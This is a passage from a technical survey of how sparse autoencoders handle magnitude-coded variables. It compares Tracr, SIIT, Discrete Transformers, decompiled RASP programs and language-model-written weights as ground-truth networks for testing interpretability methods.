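| Gated, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, cost 0.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs agree here because a gated encoder whose two parts share their directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues show. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found that gated SAEs did not shrink activations and needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for similar reconstruction quality.

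TopK looks best in the table only because no other variables compete for the *k* places. At an "x" in the final residual stream of `frac_prevs`, the token direction, the position direction and `is_x` are all 1, and the fraction is usually smaller. If each direction has its own latent and *k* is 3, the SAE drops the fraction, which is the network's output. At an "a", where `is_x` is 0, the same SAE keeps it. TopK also doesn't favor one latent over two for the digit from 0 to 9, since both solutions reconstruct it perfectly with one active latent at a time.

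Two studies measured shrinkage directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fixed which latents were active and re-optimised only their sizes to reduce the squared error. The activations of ReLU SAEs tended to rise, while those of TopK SAEs showed no such trend. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found that re-optimising closed 91% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap and raised its activations by nearly a quarter on average, but did not change the TopK SAE's mean activation. Comparisons of a feature's strength across inputs with an L1 dictionary therefore use values that are too low. In the 2024 study, the correction closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so shrinkage is not the only difference.

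*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) deliberately discards magnitude by scoring latents by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Pure cosine scoring failed because the activations were too small for the decoder to rebuild vectors of realistic length. The working version multiplies the score by the vector's size raised to a learned exponent, which ended up well below 1 after training. If the activation is proportional to *v* raised to the power 0.1, the values 1 and 0.25 become 1 and 0.87. The activation still encodes the value, but in a form that would be hard to read out linearly.

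The shape of a variable's code also matters. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE architecture assumes something about how concepts are arranged, and that SAEs which assume linear separability struggle with concepts that a single threshold cannot separate. The yes/no probes showed that a middle value of a proportional digit is such a concept. The paper's alternative encoder, SpaDE, uses distances, so it could in principle give the digit 5 its own latent. That would make the variable easier to find as a set of categories but harder to find as a number.

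Even an ordinary SAE can split a curved code across many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle and found that adding latents, each covering a small arc, slightly reduced the loss. A proportional code lies along a straight line, which has only two directions, so adding latents beyond the two opposite ones described above doesn't help. But a retrained network might bend the code, and the wave-like number codes found in language models are curved.

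### Composed features

So far each SAE had one variable to represent. When an SAE has several to represent, the L1 penalty can favour latents that combine them. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), Anders, Neo and colleagues tested this on a tiny network with known features. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, as an object has one colour and one shape. Each feature had a random magnitude. The network compressed the four features into two dimensions and stored the two members of each pair in opposite directions.

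SAEs trained on these two dimensions learned directions for combinations, such as "green circle", instead of the four original features. Changing the learning rate or the penalty strength did not reliably fix this. The SAEs separated the combinations even more cleanly when the two magnitudes were independent than when they were always equal, which surprised the researchers.

The sparsity penalty explains why training favors diagonal latents. Suppose two features have magnitudes *a* and *b* on perpendicular directions. If each feature has its own latent, the total activation is *a* + *b*. If one latent instead lies along the sum of the directions and the other along their difference, their activations are (*a* + *b*)/√2 and |*a* − *b*|/√2, which add up to √2 times the larger magnitude. When both magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, the average total is 1 for the separate latents and 0.94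 for the diagonal ones. The diagonal solution therefore has a lower average penalty, but neither of its latents represents the magnitude of a single feature. For example, magnitudes of 0.8 and 0.2 produce activations of 0.71 and 0.42.

Anders, Neo and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs learned the true features, but many still did not. By the same arithmetic, separate latents now have the lower average penalty, 0.63 against 0.77, so the penalty no longer explains the failures, and training probably got stuck in local minima. In a reply to comments, Anders called the toy case extreme and wrote that larger dictionaries had avoided such minima better in preliminary results.

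Penalizing the cosine similarity between latents did not help either. The composed directions are as far apart as the true ones, so one version of the penalty left them in place, and another made some latents collapse onto each other.

A commenter objected that nothing in the SAE's training data identifies the original axes, so learning other axes is not a failure. Anders agreed about the data but still counted the result as a failure, because researchers use SAEs to look for the features that the network was given. The same disagreement arises with the compiled network `frac_prevs`. After its first MLP, `is_x` and `tokens:x` are both 1 at every "x" and both 0 elsewhere. With λ = 0.2, the loss at an "x" is 0.38 for two separate latents and 0.27 for one merged latent. The merged latent describes the activations well, but the program has two variables there, and the attention head reads only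 one of them.

### Interference without a penalty

Without the penalty, an SAE can still return wrong magnitudes if the network stores variables in overlapping directions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs trained on reconstruction error alone in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the network stores the last two in opposite directions. The activation along their shared axis is 0.2, and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the largest feature looks smaller than the first.

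No decoder could do better on that input alone, because the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activations. The other example does show a weakness in the encoder. Three features at 120 degrees to each other have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activations exactly with two active latents, but the encoder, a single linear step followed by a ReLU, does not find them.

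Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE fully recovers the features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. Tracr variables are much less sparse, since several are active at every position, so an SAE on a compressed compiled network should run into interference even with TopK. Cui and colleagues also propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features.

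### Synthetic benchmarks

Researchers have built larger tests by generating activation vectors directly from known features, without a network. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) place 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and each active feature gets a random magnitude. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features.

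No SAE fully recovered the features, although every feature was a linear direction by construction. The best F1 for detecting whether a feature was active was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic-regression probes trained on the same activations. SAEs that pick latents one after another reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. They used the overlap between features to reduce reconstruction error.

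The experiment most relevant to magnitude coding varied the spread of the magnitudes. A larger spread brought the latents' directions closer to the true ones in every architecture, but it lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that strong activations make a direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell apart from interference. Standard L1 SAEs found the directions best in this setting, so an SAE can find the right direction despite shrinkage.

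The benchmark scores direction, firing and overall reconstruction, but not whether a latent's activation tracks its feature's magnitude. Its default magnitudes would also barely test this, because they average between 4 and 5 with a typical spread of about 0.6 before the hierarchy rescales some of them. A latent that always gave the average value would not be far off. A fraction that ranges from 0 to 1 is harder to approximate with a constant. The generator records the true magnitudes, so anyone could add a score for magnitude tracking.

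Other synthetic tests have similar gaps:

- *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 features in 50 dimensions, with five active at a time. Active values are always at least 0.5, well clear of the range where shrinkage or a threshold would remove them.
- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three of the newer architectures, including JumpReLU, explained 67–73% of the variance yet recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings. The study measures recovery by direction.
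- *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks themselves with 35 trained SAEs, three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect "oracle" that returns the true features and their exact activations.

An oracle and a damaged SAE would be just as useful for a score based on values, because they fix its top and bottom.

### Supervised dictionaries

Nobody can build an oracle for a language model, so *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes the next best reference, a dictionary computed with knowledge of the task. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it uses three attributes of each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which name came first. The vector for each attribute value is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the overall average.

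They then compared SAEs with this dictionary on whether the reconstructions can replace the real activations, whether editing the latents changes one attribute without the others, and whether descriptions of the latents agree with their effects. Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the task were competitive with the supervised dictionary at separating and controlling the attributes. An SAE can do well in this comparison even if its directions differ from the dictionary's, as long as they are equally useful. However, a researcher has to know the relevant attributes, which takes work for every new task.

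Makelov and colleagues assume that each feature is either on or off and always has the same size, which is reasonable for names but not for magnitudes. For a digit from 0 to 4 encoded in proportion to its value, with all values equally common, their method would produce five vectors equal to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 times the variable's direction. The dictionary would reconstruct the digit exactly but represent it as five categories, with a zero vector for the digit 2. A fairer reference for a number is a single direction, fitted by regression, with the value as its coefficient. In an uncompressed Tracr network, the compiler's own direction can serve as this reference.

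### A test on compiled networks

Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their InterpBench evaluation because the networks have too few features to show superposition. They still suggested that studying how the retrained networks represent their variables could help explain how ordinary networks do. The lack of superposition matters for testing whether SAEs can separate overlapping features, but it matters less for testing how they handle magnitudes, since shrinkage, splitting and merging can all occur with only one or two variables, each with its own direction.

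The nearest published experiment is in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* by O'Neill and Bui (2024). They compiled four Tracr programs, including `frac_prevs`, and used SAEs to identify which parts of the attention heads belonged to the circuit. A Tracr network always performs its task, so they made contrasting examples by adding noise to the unused parts of the heads and zeroing the used ones. They trained each SAE on a small random sample and replaced its activations with the index of the strongest latent. They assigned a part to the circuit if it produced many indices that appeared only in the normal examples.

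The method identified the circuit perfectly in all four networks. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that this was a fairly simple task because they corrupted the activations directly. The score also discards the size of every activation, so fractions of 1/3 and 1/2 that activate the same latent look identical. The experiment therefore does not show whether the SAE recovered the fraction.

Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on compressed Tracr networks to count features. No one appears to have published a test of whether an SAE recovers the value of a magnitude-coded variable in a compiled network.

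To test how encoding affects an SAE, four short programs could each read tokens from 0 to 9 and have an MLP write the digit in a different code. The first writes it one-hot, the second as a proportional magnitude, and the third as 1/(1 + digit). The fourth writes a packed code, the digit plus a tenth of the position index. Apart from any intermediate variables that the same layer computes, the MLP's output contains only the chosen code, so a researcher can train SAEs with the same settings on each program and attribute differences in the results to the encoding.

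For each SAE, the researcher would report the cosine similarity between the best latent and the variable's direction, the R² for predicting the value from that latent alone, and the R² for predicting it from all the latents. A low R² from the best latent and a high R² from all of them would mean that the SAE had split the variable across several latents, as the L1 objective should do with the proportional digit. If both R² values are low on the reciprocal code, the SAE's latents have lost the variable's values. For the packed code, the researcher would score the digit and the index separately.

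A causal check would add a later MLP that reads the digit, then replace one latent's activation with its value on another input. An MLP that rounds to the nearest digit would hide a shrinkage of 0.1, because 6.9 still rounds to 7, so the MLP should also read values close to a bucket edge. Repeating the test on the whole residual stream, with and without compression, would show how much merging and interference add to the errors caused by the magnitude code alone.

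## Other ways to obtain a network whose variables are known

Every variable in a Tracr network has a known location, value and encoding, but the network's weights are not trained. A network retrained with SIIT has realistic weights, but SIIT does not fix how the network encodes its variables. There are several other ways to pair a network with a program. For each, a tester needs to know which of location, value and encoding it fixes, how closely the weights resemble trained ones, and whether it can produce a magnitude-coded variable.

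### Networks that convert into programs

One option is to train a transformer whose architecture allows only computations that correspond to lines of code, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen did in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Each component in their networks appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so variables never overlap, and each component learns which variables to read. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the variables in such programs as typically categorical or limited to a finite grid. A tester would therefore know the variables' locations and values in a network trained by gradient descent, but would have few magnitude codes to test on.

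Zhang and colleagues keep this design but make every variable a single number. The residual stream of their Discrete Transformer is a list of numbers, *h*, and each component chooses its inputs from the list:

*u* = *S*(*W*, τ) *h*

*W* is a learned matrix with one row for each input, and *S* turns each row into weights. The temperature τ falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, which pushes each row of weights towards a single 1 with zeros elsewhere. As a result, the component ends up reading one number per input.

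In the Discrete Transformer, small MLPs, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic, and the attention heads compare one number at the receiving position with one number at each sending position. A plain head that compares two magnitudes always favours the largest or smallest value, so the Discrete Transformer first uses a learned piecewise linear function to expand each number into a vector. The head then copies only the number from the best-scoring position, unchanged, so it cannot compute the average in `frac_prevs` in one step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that gather information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

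After training, they translate the network into Python. They check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, while an earlier method for recurrent networks was fully accurate on 21. The lowest accuracies of the extracted programs were 67% on `div_3` and 2% on `magnetic`. Five more tasks, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, have continuous values, which the earlier method cannot handle. On these, the root mean squared error was at most 0.009.

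Every variable is a magnitude here, though not always one that a person would name. The program for the parity of the last two bits contains one MLP, which outputs

3.57(*x*ₜ₋₁ − 0.41)(*x*ₜ − 0.41) − 0.61

Before its final layer, the network computes a number from two bits. The number is −0.01 if both bits are 0, −1.47 if they differ and 0.63 if both are 1. The final layer combines this number with the bits to get their parity. If all four pairs of bits are equally common, a linear probe that reads only this number predicts the parity with an R² of 0.94, although the network computes the parity only at the output.

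In the program for adding the last two numbers, two heads copy the previous number, and the final layer gives one copy a weight of 1.00 and the other 0.01. A probe would find the previous number in both places, but patching would show that only one matters.

Changing the architecture can also change the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs from the network that finds the larger of two numbers, an attention head learned to select the larger number instead. A tester then has two networks that do the same task by different known mechanisms. A tester could also plant a particular variable by adding a training loss that pushes one number in the stream toward the desired value. The variables lie on separate coordinates, as in an uncompressed Tracr network, so the tester should also rotate the stream.

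### Programs recovered from existing networks

Researchers can also start with an ordinary trained transformer and look for the program it runs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. The first stage rewrites the network exactly as a program in a variant of RASP, with a separate variable for every path through the network, assuming that a linear function can replace each layer normalisation. The program has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, but 16,201,616 lines for one with four such layers.

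The second stage removes the parts of the program that have little effect on the output, then tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple standard operations. For the task of finding the most frequent token, it reduced both of these programs to three lines. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

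They trained small networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least some networks still worked on the longer inputs for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The method recovered programs for all eight tasks and 9 of the 14 languages. It failed on the other six tasks and languages, where no network worked on the longer inputs.

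This is good evidence that small trained transformers that generalise to longer inputs often run short RASP programs. The failures are harder to interpret, because the network may have no short program, or the method may have missed it. Huang and colleagues kept the best-generalising network for each task, so the results do not show how often ordinary training produces such a network. They doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but think language models may contain such programs for individual tasks.

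One recovered program contains a magnitude code that nobody planted. The task is to predict which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, where "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one and the depth never exceeds four. An attention head averages over all tokens so far to get the fractions *f*(a), *f*(b) and *f*(bos). An MLP then allows "a" if *f*(a) − *f*(b) < 4*f*(bos), "b" if *f*(a) > *f*(b), and the end of the string if *f*(a) = *f*(b).

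The difference *f*(a) − *f*(b) equals the depth divided by the number of tokens, including bos. It is 1/2 at depth 1 after one bracket, but only 2/9 at depth 2 after eight brackets. A linear probe for depth that reads the three fractions would therefore do poorly, even though the network's decisions are correct. The network can work without a separate depth variable because all its comparisons hold at any scale. The weights also determine the directions that hold the fractions, since the head writes its average through a known matrix.

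The recovered program is a weaker reference than a compiled one because it comes from an interpretability method that relies on ablation. A method that gives a different result is therefore not necessarily wrong. A tester could check the program by patching the fractions and comparing the network's predictions with the rules above.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler network to recover RASP programs from Tracr weights. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and gave each weight matrix to the decompiler as one token. On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original program.

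The decompiler writes each line as a function and up to three inputs, and does not report whether the result is one-hot or numerical. If it correctly identifies `selector_width`, a reader who knows Tracr can infer that the network contains a 1/(1 + *w*) variable, but the decompiler has not identified that encoding itself. The training data also excludes programs that average non-categorical values over several positions, which apparently rules out programs like `frac_prevs`.

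Pairs of the generated programs could still be used to test whether a method distinguishes networks that have the same behaviour but different algorithms. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, but only about 5% had duplicate code.

Weight-sparse transformers come closer to ordinary language models. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained them on Python code while forcing about 99% of the weights to zero, so that the remaining weights form small, readable circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a yes-or-no rule for those places. They then restored the weight only where the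 rule held, or only where it did not, to see which recovered the lost performance.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model trained on code | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

These models have no known variables, so a tester cannot use them as ground truth. Yes-or-no rules, like descriptions of SAE latents, also leave out magnitudes.

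### Weights written by language models

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could write the weights of a small neural network in one reply, without running code or training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a simplified version of Breakout. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report.

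The original Breakout network is a plain feed-forward network with 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are non-zero. Its first layer uses only 6 of its 32 units. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its input weights are in the hundreds, so Goworek and colleagues describe its units as on/off switches. Such a unit stores a yes-or-no variable, and the size of its activation carries no further information.

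Goworek and colleagues do not report how the four first-layer units encode the landing column, so it could still be a magnitude. If a unit's activation were the distance between the ball's landing column and the paddle, a large weight in the next layer would turn even a distance of one column into a clear decision. A tester could settle this by listing each unit's activations over many game states. A unit with two distinct values would be a switch, while one with evenly spaced values would use a proportional code.

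The explanation of this network has unusually strong support. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two language models, which could not run the network, and asked each to translate them into Python. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both agreed with the design Astra described.

The approach works less well when nobody can write a short program for the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Matching each image to the most similar of the ten average digit images gave 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reached 96.7%.

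Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of networks for 13 algorithmic tasks, twice each, starting from a small transformer template. The model could revise the weights after seeing the network's accuracy, but could not train the network. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples, and the smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters.

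One of these networks almost certainly uses magnitude codes. It finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (*A*, *B*) with (|*A* − *B*|, min(*A*, *B*)). For example, 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, and finally 6 and 0. Mehta and colleagues report that each step uses three ReLU units. If *A* and *B* are magnitudes, three units are enough:

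|*A* − *B*| = ReLU(*A* − *B*) + ReLU(*B* − *A*)

min(*A*, *B*) = ReLU(*A*) − ReLU(*A* − *B*)

If both numbers were one-hot, Tracr's lookup table would need up to a million hidden units to cover all pairs of numbers with up to three digits. The network repeats the step 1,000 times, as the pair 999 and 1 requires.

A tester could ask a language model to write the same algorithm with a one-hot, proportional or packed code. Unlike Tracr, a language model does not guarantee that the weights match its description, so the tester should run the algorithm alongside the network and compare every variable.

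Asking a language model to describe an existing trained network is much less reliable. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of an image classifier whose outputs were in an unusual order. The model correctly found the group of outputs for vehicles, but every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong, apparently because it relied on the usual order.

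### A known network inside a language model

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small model to write children's stories one character at a time, then compiled it into 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an openly available language model. The larger model passes story requests to the small one and answers other requests itself.

During training, Chawla and Dhiman restricted the small model's arithmetic so that the compiled layers could reproduce it exactly. Each hidden unit adds up integers to get a sum *z*, then outputs 1 if *z* reaches a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units compute this step the way Tracr's MLPs compute a bucket edge, but with a slope of 1, which is steep enough because *z* is always a whole number. The larger model uses bfloat16, which can't represent every whole number above 256 exactly, so they also limited the range of each sum.

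The characters are one-hot and the hidden units are binary, but the sums are magnitudes. To save space, each hidden unit writes directly into the sums for the next layer, so the residual stream holds these sums rather than the 6,400 hidden values. The scores for the 64 possible next characters are also stored as whole numbers. An integer version of the small model gives the exact value of every sum, and the compiled model matched it in all the reported checks. The restrictions made the small model worse at predicting text than an ordinary comparison model (1.145 bits per character against 0.894).

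The weights come from training, so most of the sums have known values but no known meaning. A tester could plant a meaningful sum by setting a first-layer unit's weights to 1 for the letter "e" in each of the last 16 positions and to 0 for everything else. The sum would then be the number of "e"s in those positions, stored as a proportional magnitude inside a real language model. But the compiled layers write nothing during ordinary text, and the original layers add nothing during stories, so the test would not show whether a method can separate the planted variable from the language model's own features.

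### Choosing a network

The table compares these options with Tracr and SIIT.

| Network | Known location | Known value | Known encoding | Weights | Magnitude-coded variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | yes | yes | yes | calculated | yes, if marked as numerical |
| SIIT | component only | yes | no | trained | possible, but not controlled |
| Transformer Programs | yes | yes | yes | trained, restricted architecture | uncommon |
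| Discrete Transformer | yes | after extraction | yes | trained, restricted architecture | every variable |
| Ordinary transformer with a recovered program | approximate | approximate | approximate | trained | bracket fractions |
| Weight-sparse transformer | no | no | no | trained, mostly zero | unknown |
| Written by a language model | described, needs checking | needs checking | described, needs checking | written directly | almost certain in the divisor network |
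| LM² | yes | yes | yes | small model trained, then compiled | sums and output scores |

Tracr is still the best choice for comparing encodings on a fixed task, because the tester can change the encoding and leave the rest of the program alone. The Discrete Transformer suits tests on continuous values learned by gradient descent, provided the tester checks the extracted formulas. Among ordinary trained transformers, the bracket network is the best candidate, because its fractions are magnitudes and the tester can work out from its program exactly what patching them should do.
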